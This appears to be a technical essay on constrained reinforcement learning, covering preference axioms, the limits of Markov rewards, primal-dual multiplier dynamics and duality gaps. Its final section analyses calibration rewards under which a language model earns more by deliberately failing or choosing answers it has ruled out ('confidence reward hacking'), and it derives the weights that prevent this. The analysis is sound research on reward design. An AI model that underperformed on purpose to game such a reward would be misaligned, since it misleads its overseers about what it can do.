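The goal is to maximise the task return while keeping the second return at 0 or above. Option A is RL or RR with equal probability, for a task return of 0.5 and a second return of 0. Option B is always LL, for a task return of 1 and a second return of −1. B misses the threshold, so A is better. Mixing A equally with RR gives returns of 0.25 and 0.5, while mixing B equally with RR gives 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the threshold, but the one with B has the higher task return, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

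Bowling and colleagues hold that someone who prefers A to B should keep that preference however likely the choice is to arise. The problem becomes practical if the environment tosses the coin. On tails, RR happens whatever the agent does, and on heads the agent takes A or B. Before the toss, the designer wants the agent to take B on heads, but after the coin lands on heads, a designer who applies the same threshold to what remains wants A. A defender of constraints can answer that the threshold was always on the average over both branches, so nobody should apply it afresh after the toss. That answer is consistent, but it makes the right action on heads depend on what would have happened on tails.

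For continuity, let option D toss a fair coin between LR and RR, for returns of 0 and 0. A is better than D, and D is better than LL, which misses the threshold. Continuity requires some mixture of A and LL that is exactly as good as D. There is none, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of LL pushes the second return below 0, and without that chance the mixture is simply A. So a tiny probability outweighs the whole difference in task return between A and D. (The published example uses RR as the infeasible history, which contradicts its own payoffs. With LL the argument works.)

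*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) describes independence as often the most controversial of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and cites the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles violate it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising. Under this narrower version, a bonus for random behaviour no longer conflicts with the axioms, but a constraint still does, because all the coin tosses in the four-history example can happen in the environment.

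### What a longer memory can repair

A preference that breaks only the fifth axiom is easier to accommodate, because the designer can add information about the past to the state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study a designer who must convey a task to an agent through a reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures, and give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

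One of their counterexamples, adapted to the courier, concerns predictability. Suppose the robot goes through two corridors, and in each it either gives way to pedestrians or goes first. Pedestrians can learn to expect either habit, so the designer accepts a robot that always gives way or one that always goes first, but not one that switches. The return is an amount for the first corridor plus an amount for the second. The two consistent policies' returns therefore add up to the same total as the two inconsistent policies' returns, so the consistent policies cannot both beat both of the others. If the state also records what the robot did in the previous corridor, a reward for doing the same again solves the problem.

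Bowling and colleagues propose this remedy for a designer who dislikes risk. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty on variance, the best policy is to choose the number it did not receive the first time, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if the state includes the first number.

The remedy reproduces the best policy here, but not the designer's whole preference. A variance penalty also violates independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain 1 ranks above a certain 0, but a fair coin flip between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and ranks below a certain 0.

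Bowling and colleagues don't offer the remedy for constraints, and it would not work for a threshold on an average. In the four-history example, one constrained optimum is a coin toss between RL and RR. Even if the designer can assign any reward to each complete history, the coin toss can maximize expected reward only if choosing RL every time does too, and that choice has a second return of −1.

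Memory does help if the designer wants the limit to hold in every run. The state can include a running total of the second reward, and the agent can receive a penalty of 2 if the total ends below 0. LL and RL then score −1, LR scores −2, and RR has the highest score, 0. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) for a method of this type, which augments the state so that an agent can pursue goals such as keeping a return within a range.

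### A reward that changes during learning

An agent can meet a threshold on an average if its reward is allowed to change while it learns. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. These include CMDPs and pure exploration, in which the agent tries to spread its time as evenly as possible over states and actions. The paper shows that in general no fixed reward has the same solutions as such a problem, since a deterministic policy may be unable to spread its time evenly.

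Their method turns the problem into a game played in rounds. In each round, a "cost player" sets a reward in response to the agent's earlier policies, and the agent trains on that reward with an ordinary algorithm. Under suitable conditions on both players, the average of the agent's policies approaches the solution, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds. For the courier with a threshold of 7, the reward would be r₀ + λr₁, with λ moving above and below 2.5. It would keep to its lane in some rounds and creep along the wall in others, and the average of these policies would approach the coin toss.

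The agent trains on one reward at a time, which supports the paper's title. But the method still needs the threshold, because the cost player uses it to set the next reward. Also, the guarantee covers only the average policy, and the policy from the last round may well miss the threshold.

### Ranking the policies that fall short

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They reason that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward has to distinguish better from worse among the policies that training does find. If a reward only had to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist, but the designer might have to know the policy already to write that reward.

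They prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Their constrained ranking orders policies below a threshold by the constrained return, and policies that reach it by the other return. No weighted sum reproduces this ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold, so no single Markov reward does either.

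For the courier with a predictability threshold of 6, that ranking is lane, wall, stopping at random, weaving. A weight of 2 puts them in the right order, with scores of 19, 18, 11 and 10. But a robot that keeps to its lane in 99 runs out of 100 and weaves in the other has a task return of 7.03 and a predictability of 5.94. It just misses the threshold, so it should rank below the wall, yet at a weight of 2 it scores 18.91 to the wall's 18. No other weight works either, because ranking every near miss below the wall takes a weight of at least 2.5, and ranking the lane above the wall takes a weight below 2.5.

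The proof is sound, but I suspect few designers would choose the constraint here, since meeting it means making five fewer deliveries to gain the last 0.06 of required predictability.

### Is a calibration threshold a coherent preference?

Suppose a designer wants a question-answering system to be "at least 90 per cent calibrated, then as accurate as possible", meaning that its stated confidence may differ from its actual success rate by up to 10 percentage points on average. Suppose also that the designer has three models. A cautious model always reports 70 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time. A bold model always reports 100 per cent and is right 80 per cent of the time. A third model reports 50 per cent and is right 50 per cent of the time. The designer can use the cautious or the bold model for every question, or send a random half of the questions to the third model.

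| System | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60% | 10 points |
| Bold model | 80% | 20 points |
| Cautious model and third model | 55% | 5 points |
| Bold model and third model | 65% | 10 points |

The rule ranks the cautious model above the bold one when either works alone, but below it when the third model takes half the questions. This is the same reversal as in the four-history example. A user who receives an overconfident answer from the bold model gains nothing from another user's well-calibrated one. If the designer cares about each answer separately, it is hard to argue that the rule captures what they want.

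It is easier to defend if exceeding 10 points has a real consequence. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 answers and withdraws the system if the gap is larger than that. The relevant outcome is then the whole record of answers, and a designer can coherently value a record by its accuracy if it passes and at zero if it fails. Maximising the expected value of the record satisfies the first four axioms, so a single reward that depends on the record so far can express the goal. That reward would also favour a safety margin, because a system with an expected gap of exactly 10 points might fail the audit by chance.

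Another defence is that calibration takes strict priority over accuracy, but that would not justify stopping at 90 per cent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that preferences which satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority. Such preferences satisfy independence, which constraints can violate. But under strict priority, even the smallest improvement in calibration outweighs any gain in accuracy. A model that writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, so it would rank above a more accurate model with imperfect calibration. The paper recommends priority rankings only for objectives that cannot be traded off.

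A designer might also reject completeness and hold that calibration and accuracy have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward rules out such goals and urges researchers to be open to other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho likewise list constraints among the ways of stating goals that can express more than a Markov reward. They also treat the choice of axioms as an open question, so Abel, who co-authored the five-axiom theorem, does not seem to think it settles which goals are legitimate.

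Without an audit or some other sharp penalty for missing the threshold, the 90 per cent rule looks to me like a stand-in for an exchange rate that the designer doesn't know. One can test this by telling the designer the rate. Szepesvári describes the optimal multipliers as conversion factors between rewards. For the courier with a threshold of 7, the multiplier is 2.5, so the last unit of predictability means 2.5 fewer deliveries. A designer who lowers the threshold after learning this was already weighing the two objectives against each other.

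A threshold can still be safer than a weight when the rate is known only roughly. Near a weight of 2.5, a small error in the weight can send the courier from the lane to the wall, whereas raising the threshold from 7 to 7.1 reduces deliveries by only 0.25 if the courier may randomise.

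## Theory and simulation: how learning algorithms set the weight

A designer who sets a threshold doesn't need to know how much weight to give each objective, because a learning algorithm can search for the weight during training. The standard algorithm, the primal-dual method, trains the policy on a weighted sum of the objectives, checks whether the policy meets the threshold, and adjusts the weight. This method often finds the right weight but still ends with the wrong policy.

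### The two updates

The method starts from the Lagrangian, which is the weighted sum with the threshold built in:

L(π, λ) = V(r₀) + λ (V(r₁) − θ), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises it. If a policy misses the threshold, the bracket is negative, and raising λ lowers L without limit. If a policy meets the threshold, the lowest value of L is its task return. The constrained optimum is therefore the policy with the highest L when λ is chosen to minimise L for each policy.

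Let φ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Round k then consists of two updates with step sizes α and η:

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ + α × (gradient of V(r₀) + λₖ V(r₁) with respect to φ)

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ − η (V(r₁) − θ))

The first step is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r₀ + λₖr₁. The second raises λ when the policy falls short of the threshold and lowers λ when the policy exceeds it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

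Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, analyse a version in which the agent trains almost to convergence before each change of λ. The made-up courier robot, with a predictability threshold of 7, η = 0.2 and λ starting at 0, first weaves and falls 7 short, so λ rises to 1.4. It then keeps to its lane and falls 1 short, so λ rises by 0.2 per round until 2.6. Now the robot creeps along the wall and exceeds the threshold by 1, so λ drops back to 2.4. From then on the robot alternates between lane and wall. λ stays within 0.1 of its correct value, 2.5, but the final policy either misses the threshold or makes 2.5 fewer deliveries than the coin toss would.

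### Why the iterates swing

Szepesvári reproduces this behaviour in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* with a problem in one variable: minimise x subject to x ≥ 1/2. Here x is the probability of taking the first of two actions. That action costs 1 in task reward and earns 1 in the second reward, while the other action earns nothing. The solution is x = 1/2. Since this is a minimisation, the signs in the Lagrangian flip:

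L(x, λ) = x + λ (1/2 − x)

and the updates become

x ← x + α (λ − 1)

λ ← λ + η (1/2 − x)

with x kept between 0 and 1, and λ at 0 or above.

The direction in which x moves depends only on λ, and the direction in which λ moves depends only on x. Suppose x is below 1/2 and rising. Then λ also rises until x reaches 1/2, so x is moving fastest as it passes the solution. It keeps rising until λ falls below 1, by which time x is well above 1/2. The same then happens in the other direction, so the pair (x, λ) circles the solution (1/2, 1).

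When both step sizes equal α and both updates use the previous round's values, each round multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). For α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent per round and 37 per cent per full turn. If x and λ start at a distance of 0.1 from the solution, x reaches the edge of its allowed range in the sixth turn. Li and colleagues derive the same outward spiral for bilinear problems in general, where the objective is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. If the update of λ uses the new x instead of the old one, the pair stops spiralling outwards but still never settles.

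### Which variable should move slowly

A common remedy is to let the two step sizes shrink at different rates. Szepesvári simulated the problem with each variable in turn as the slower one, and only the slower variable converged. With steps of 1/k for x and 1/√k for λ, x moved ever more slowly relative to λ and settled at 1/2. With the step sizes swapped, λ settled at 1 while x kept swinging between 0 and 1, the two deterministic policies.

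This happens because the fast variable adjusts fully to each value of the slow one. If λ is slow, x falls to 0 when λ = 0.99 and rises to 1 when λ = 1.01, and no value of λ holds it at 1/2. If x is slow, λ rises sharply when x = 0.49, which pushes x back up, and drops sharply when x = 0.51, which lets x fall. The swings in λ are wide, but x moves too little during each one to get far from 1/2.

Szepesvári objects that nearly all the two-timescale papers on learning in CMDPs put the multiplier on the slow timescale, where this argument suggests the policy cannot converge. His examples include Vivek Borkar's pioneering work and a later paper by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor. He suspects that researchers do this for convenience, because a slow multiplier lets them reuse any existing MDP algorithm for the policy and simplifies the analysis. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) raise a practical problem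 with the same choice in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*: training may go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

The objection matters most when the constrained optimum is randomised. With a threshold of 6, by contrast, the courier keeps to its lane as soon as λ passes 0.5, meets the threshold exactly, and λ stops changing. A fast multiplier does not fully solve the problem either. Szepesvári had seen no full analysis of his proposal, and he was worried that it oscillated and converged slowly on such a simple problem.

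### Averaging, damping and optimism

The swings do cancel out on average, as they do in the game that Zahavy and colleagues describe. Each round adds at least η times the current shortfall to λ, so after K rounds the average shortfall is at most

(λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK)

As long as λ stays bounded, this shrinks towards zero, however much the individual policies oscillate. A "mixture policy" that picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each run therefore comes close to meeting the threshold. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that a mixture policy requires storing every intermediate policy. That would be impractical for a large language model, and developers normally deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

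The focus of recent theory is therefore the last iterate. One approach comes from control engineering. Stooke and colleagues observe that λ is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and that this kind of control typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the violation. They add one term proportional to the current violation and another that depends on its trend. In the one-variable problem, a proportional term with a gain of 1 makes the swings shrink by about 5 per cent per round when both step sizes are 0.1. This term is zero at x = 1/2, so it doesn't shift the solution. In their robot simulations, the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises the idea with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and includes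 both earlier update rules as special cases.

Regularisation also damps the swings, but it moves the solution. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, add an entropy bonus of strength τ to the policy's objective and shrink the multiplier slightly in every round:

λₖ₊₁ = (1 − ητ) λₖ − η (V(r₁) − θ), kept between 0 and a cap

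If λ settles between those limits, the two sides balance only when θ − V(r₁) = τλ, so the final policy falls short of the threshold by τλ. With λ = 2.5 and τ = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25. A smaller τ reduces the shortfall but damps the swings less, so convergence takes longer.

Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a regularised method of this kind, starting from a well-trained policy, needs at most roughly 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations to bring the last policy within ε of the optimum and of the threshold. Halving the error can therefore take about 11 times as much computation. If the algorithm solves the policy problem accurately in every round, the figure is 1/ε², and halving the error can take four times as much. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs doesn't require every state to have some chance of being the starting state. These rates assume exact returns. When the agent has to estimate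 returns while exploring, Tran and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε⁶ episodes for problems whose states can all be listed in a table. That improves on an earlier 1/ε¹⁴, but halving the error still takes 64 times as much data.

Optimistic methods get rid of the rotation by extrapolating. A simple one follows 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of the current gradient gₜ, on the assumption that the latest change in the gradient will continue. In the one-variable problem with steps of 0.1, the distance from the solution then shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per round, whereas with the ordinary method it grew by 0.5 per cent.

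Li and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for an optimistic method in language-model alignment, with a KL penalty towards a reference model. They make three assumptions:

- Some policy exceeds every threshold by a positive margin, which is known as Slater's condition.
- All rewards lie within fixed bounds.
- The reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability p_min.

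With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one, plus the squared error in the multipliers, is at most a constant times ρᵗ⁻¹ after t rounds, for some ρ below 1. This result applies when the algorithm can set every response probability directly. For a model with shared parameters, the guarantee also requires that log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, that each update has limited error, and that some policy the model can represent satisfies Slater's condition. Even then, the algorithm is only guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size is the error per round multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 if ρ = 0.99.

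For language models, the third assumption is true but not very informative. Softmax probabilities are always positive, but a particular long response can have an extremely small probability. The size of the neighbourhood depends on p_min, so the neighbourhood may be too large to be useful. In a two-action test with steps of 0.6, the plain updates kept oscillating while the optimistic ones converged. Li and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model. The optimistic version met its safety constraint and the plain one did worse, but the researchers had deliberately chosen step sizes that would make the plain method unstable. In that test they extrapolated only the multiplier's gradient and trained the policy with a standard algorithm, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

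### The duality gap and neural networks

Finding the best λ helps only if the maximum of the Lagrangian L at that λ equals P*, the highest task return of any policy that meets the threshold. Let D* be the lowest value of this maximum over all λ. D* is never below P*, and the difference between them is the duality gap. If the courier may not randomise and has only its original four policies, its best policy at a threshold of 7 is the wall, so P* = 2. The Lagrangian gives D* = 4.5, at λ = 2.5, so the gap is 2.5. Randomising closes the gap, because the coin toss has a task return of exactly 4.5.

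Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards that satisfies Slater's condition, provided the agent may use any randomised policy. This isn't obvious, because a return is not a concave function of the action probabilities. They treat the best task return as a function of the threshold. This function is concave because mixing the occupancy measures of two policies gives a third policy with returns in between. A straight line can therefore touch its graph from above at any threshold that some policy exceeds. The line has slope −λ*, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, and its height at θ is D*.

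A neural network of fixed size cannot represent every policy. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the parameters matches its action probabilities in every state with a total absolute error of at most ε. Paternain and colleagues show that the network's dual value D*_φ then satisfies

P* ≥ D*_φ ≥ P* − (B₀ + λ′B) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the sizes of the task reward and the second reward, and λ′ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold. If both rewards lie between −1 and 1, λ′ = 2.5, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 3.5, on a scale where no return can exceed 100. With ε = 0.1 it could be 35. A threshold near the limit of what is achievable makes λ′ large, and if the stricter threshold is infeasible, λ′ is infinite and the bound is empty.

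Paternain and colleagues illustrated this with a grid world in which the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When an exact planner solved each round, the gap effectively vanished. It grew when they forced the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy at all. They also warn that many networks in use are not flexible enough for the theorem, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution. A courier with such a network could only steer somewhere between two separate paths, with some noise, rather than choose one of them at random.

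*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar bound on the gap for language models, (β + B + Bλ′)ν, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty and ν measures how closely the model can imitate an arbitrary policy. The factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears because a response counts as a single action. Nobody can practically measure ν, because it refers to every conceivable policy, so the bound mainly explains why a more expressive model should do better.

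All these results assume the designer knows how the environment behaves or can sample from it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent must meet its constraint in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the uncertainty is removed.

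### Switching between objectives

An algorithm can also work without a multiplier. In Xu, Liang and Lan's *CRPO* (2020), the algorithm starts each round by estimating the constrained return. If the policy meets the threshold to within a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to improve only the task return. Otherwise, it takes one step to improve only the constrained return.

In the one-variable problem, x then decreases while it is above 1/2 minus the tolerance and increases while it is below. It ends up within about one step of that point, which is close to the randomised optimum that a slow multiplier could not reach. No penalty accumulates, whereas under the primal-dual method λ can take many rounds to return to zero after the policy has met the threshold.

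Xu and colleagues prove that both the loss in task return and the constraint violation shrink like 1/√T over T rounds. They compare this with an earlier primal-dual result, in which the violation shrinks like 1/T^¼ when a neural network or similar function represents the policy. Cutting the violation to a tenth thus takes 100 times as many rounds with switching and 10,000 times as many with the older method. But the switching algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the rounds that passed the check, so this guarantee doesn't cover the last policy either.

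*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead computes a fresh multiplier at each update, so no penalty accumulates. In its experiments, the constrained quantity went almost straight to the limit, while the primal-dual method often corrected too much or too little. In the experiments of *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), however, the 2017 method missed its constraint in all four tasks because of approximation errors in estimating the constraint.

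### Infeasible thresholds, slack thresholds and noise

If no policy can meet the threshold, λ grows without limit. With a predictability threshold of 9, the courier robot falls at least 1 short in every round, so λ rises by at least η each time and deliveries soon count for almost nothing by comparison. The robot ends up creeping along the wall, with a task return of 2. Switching fails in the same way because every step goes to the constraint and none to the task. The outcome is much better if the threshold is on the task. If a designer demands 11 deliveries when the maximum is 10, the weight on deliveries keeps rising and the robot weaves, which is the best policy for the task.

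A feasible threshold can temporarily cause the same kind of damage. Suppose η = 0.1 and a half-trained robot falls 3 short of its threshold for 100 rounds, which raises λ by 30. If the robot later exceeds the threshold by 1, λ needs 300 rounds to come back down, and for much of that time the agent trains almost entirely on predictability. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that this accumulated term grows rapidly when the constraint is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces the running total with a weighted average. Many implementations cap λ, which limits the damage, but if the cap is below the correct multiplier, the agent never meets the threshold.

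If the best task policy already meets the threshold, the threshold is slack, so the multiplier λ falls to zero and the second objective has no effect. This is correct behaviour, but a designer who doesn't check λ may believe that the agent has learned to be predictable when it has only learned the task.

Noise causes trouble because the algorithm has only an estimate of V(r₁) from a limited number of runs. If a model is right about half the time, its success rate over 100 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a single batch can hardly distinguish a calibration gap of 10 points from one of 5. Since λ cannot go below zero, random errors can also keep it positive on average when the threshold is slack, which reduces task performance even though the constraint should have no effect. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025)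 found that a fixed multiplier matched or outperformed an adaptive one on two search problems, and attributed the difference to noisy early estimates. Those problems did not involve reinforcement learning, but the mechanism would be the same.

A separate multiplier for each state would prevent easy states from making up for hard ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is difficult. A neural network that outputs the multipliers oscillates more than a single multiplier does, partly because it can wrongly penalise safe states close to dangerous ones.

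### Fixed weights and local optima

A fixed weight avoids these dynamics, but training can still miss the best policy for that weight. When a table stores the action probabilities separately for each state, suitable algorithms provably reach that policy. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this guarantee fails with neural networks, where the returns are complicated functions of shared parameters. An update that improves one objective can make another worse, and training may stop where the weighted gains and losses cancel, even though a better policy exists.

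They show this in a toy problem with two objectives, two parameters and equal weights, using four starting points. Optimizing the weighted sum stopped before reaching the Pareto front from some of these points, while their own method reached it from all four. Each step of their method searches for the smallest parameter change that improves every objective by at least a set amount. If a constraint is violated, the step addresses only that constraint.

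They then tested their method on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots, replacing one part at a time. When a weighted sum replaced the conflict-free update, the robots still met their constraints but achieved worse combinations of speed and energy use. Replacing the method's constraint handling with multipliers made the constraints unstable. Most of the methods they tested, including some with weighted sums, did well on a simulated walking task, so local optima are not a problem on every task. Their method may find only a narrow part of the Pareto front because it never lets any objective get worse.

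To help tell a local optimum from a badly chosen weight, the designer can compute the combined reward of the policy trained on the task alone. If this is higher than the combined reward of the policy trained on both objectives, training got stuck in a local optimum, and a better optimiser might help. If it is lower, the combined reward favours the policy that is worse at the task, as it favoured "Unknown" in Tan and colleagues' experiment, and better training would make the problem worse.

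### Choosing a weight or a threshold

The methods ask the designer for different numbers.

| Method | Main choice | Further settings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weight: task return given up per unit of prediction return | None |
| Primal-dual | Threshold: a level of performance | Starting value, step size and cap of the multiplier |
| Switching | Threshold: a level of performance | Tolerance |

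A weight is hard to choose in advance because its effect depends on the scale of both rewards and on which policies are available. Paternain and colleagues note that there is no straightforward relation between the weight and the resulting return, and that tuning weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments to find the largest multiplier up to which the agent kept more than 75 per cent of its unconstrained return. This was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two, so a weight that worked well in one task could be too large for another.

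Thresholds transfer more easily. Chen, Pham and colleagues trained a model to write database queries and required, among other things, that at least 95 per cent of its responses have the correct format and at least 95 per cent of its queries run. Those percentages mean the same thing for any model and dataset. But the designer has to know roughly what is achievable, because an infeasible threshold on the prediction objective can lead the learning algorithm to sacrifice the task altogether. Designers who don't know the right threshold beforehand can use the algorithm in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2021), which learns a set of constraint-satisfying policies to choose from.

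The primal-dual method also requires tuning. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated safety tasks, a high starting value for the multiplier makes exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing its task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. A large step size causes oscillations, and a small one slows convergence. These settings mainly affect how training reaches the threshold, whereas the weight in a weighted sum determines which policy is optimal.

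## Theory: when rewarding accurate forecasts pays for failure

In most problems, the safe range for a weight can be found only by trial and error or from loose bounds. But when the agent forecasts its own success, simple algebra gives the exact weight at which failing on purpose starts to earn more reward than trying to succeed.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a language model answers a question and states a confidence c. It earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus k times the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected Brier score is

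p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misjudging the confidence, and an honest report, c = p, reduces it to zero. The second term is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. No choice of c can reduce it, but a different answer can, because it vanishes when success or failure is certain. With an honest report, the expected reward is

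p − k p(1 − p)

At k = 1 this equals p², so an answer with a better chance of being correct always earns more. Damani and colleagues proved that, under their reward, the honestly reported answer most likely to be correct earns the most.

Tan and colleagues' "Unknown" example uses a weight of k = 2, which gives an honest attempt an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 1/2, while deliberate failure at a confidence of 0 earns 0. For any k above 1, an honest attempt earns more than deliberate failure only if p exceeds 1 − 1/k.

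| Weight k | An attempt beats deliberate failure above | A small rise in p pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If the designer drops the reward for correctness and keeps only the Brier score, the model scores better by failing deliberately than by giving any answer it doubts even slightly.

The last column, (k − 1)/2k, gives the chance of being correct at which the expected reward stops falling and starts to rise. This matters when the model cannot guarantee failure. At k = 2, the expected reward is −0.08 for an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being correct and −0.12 for one with a 20 per cent chance, so the worse answer has the higher expected reward. At 40 per cent, which is past the turning point, a slightly better answer would earn slightly more, but giving up would earn more than either.

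The question format also matters. On a true-or-false question, if one choice has probability p of being correct, the other has probability 1 − p. The uncertainty term is the same for both, so the likelier choice earns more at any weight. With four options, a less likely choice can earn more. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. At k = 2, the option it has ruled out earns 0 and the other three earn less than 0. A multiple-choice test therefore allows confidence reward hacking even without an "Unknown" option.

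### Why the limit is 1

Subtracting twice the Brier score amounts to doubling Damani and colleagues' reward and then charging the model 1 for every correct answer:

1 − 2(1 − c)² = 2 [1 − (1 − c)²] − 1

The reward for a wrong answer is simply doubled, to −2c². For a general k, the factor is k and the charge is k − 1. Only a model that is likely to be right recovers the charge through the larger reward.

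The same reasoning works for any proper scoring rule. Suppose p rises slightly and the model raises its stated confidence to match. The old confidence was already the best one for the old p, so adjusting it has almost no effect on the expected reward. Nearly all of the change comes from being right more often, so the gain per unit of p is the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. If a wrong answer receives a higher reward than a correct one at some confidence, a model at that confidence gains by being wrong more often. For the Brier score with weight k, the reward at confidence 0 is 1 − k for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so k must not exceed 1.

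Damani and colleagues state the condition for a fixed correctness reward λ and a proper scoring rule S that charges S(c, 1) for a correct answer and S(c, 0) for a wrong one. Higher success probabilities always earn at least as much if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. (The last line of the published proof drops λ and flips a sign, but the condition is correct.)

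### The logarithmic score

The other common proper scoring rule charges −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A correct answer at a confidence near 0 then costs an unlimited amount, so no finite λ satisfies the condition. With a weight of 1, the expected reward of an honest attempt is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Tan and colleagues calculate that this is negative until p reaches about 0.648. A model that is right half the time earns −0.19 per attempt and would do better to fail on purpose, so this reward discourages even more attempts than the Brier score does at k = 2. A model may not learn to exploit this, though. Damani and colleagues saw a collapse on a toy task but not on ordinary questions.

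Lowering the weight moves the break-even point closer to zero, but never to zero. At a weight of 0.1, deliberate failure raises the expected reward only on questions that the model has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues consider hacking unlikely in practice at weights this small.

Clipping removes the rest of the problem. If the designer restricts confidences to the range from ε to 1 − ε, the worst case is a correct answer at confidence ε, and the reward is safe when the weight is at most

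1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This is 0.22 for ε = 0.01 and 0.14 for ε = 0.001. Tan and colleagues use a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which is safe for confidences of 1/203 and above. Their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, which the researchers convert to a fraction of at least 1/202, so every possible report is in the safe range. If the weight stays at 1, clipping is of little use, because it would have to restrict the model's confidences to between about 27 and 73 per cent.

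Restricting reports to whole numbers does little harm to honesty. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best report is always one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability.

### Which rewards are safe in general

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call it non-hackable if it has three properties:

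- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Proper scoring: for every p, the expected reward is highest at c = p.
- Best effort: with honest reports, the expected reward rises with p.

There is also a weak version, which permits ties. A reward for correctness alone satisfies it, since it never scores a wrong answer above a correct one, but it does not reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately.

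The first property turns out to follow from the second. Proper scoring requires that at c = p a small change in confidence gains nothing on balance:

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

As confidence increases, f rises and g falls, so the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence. A designer who knows that a reward is a proper scoring rule therefore only needs to check that a correct answer at a confidence close to 0 earns at least as much as a wrong one to establish the weak version.

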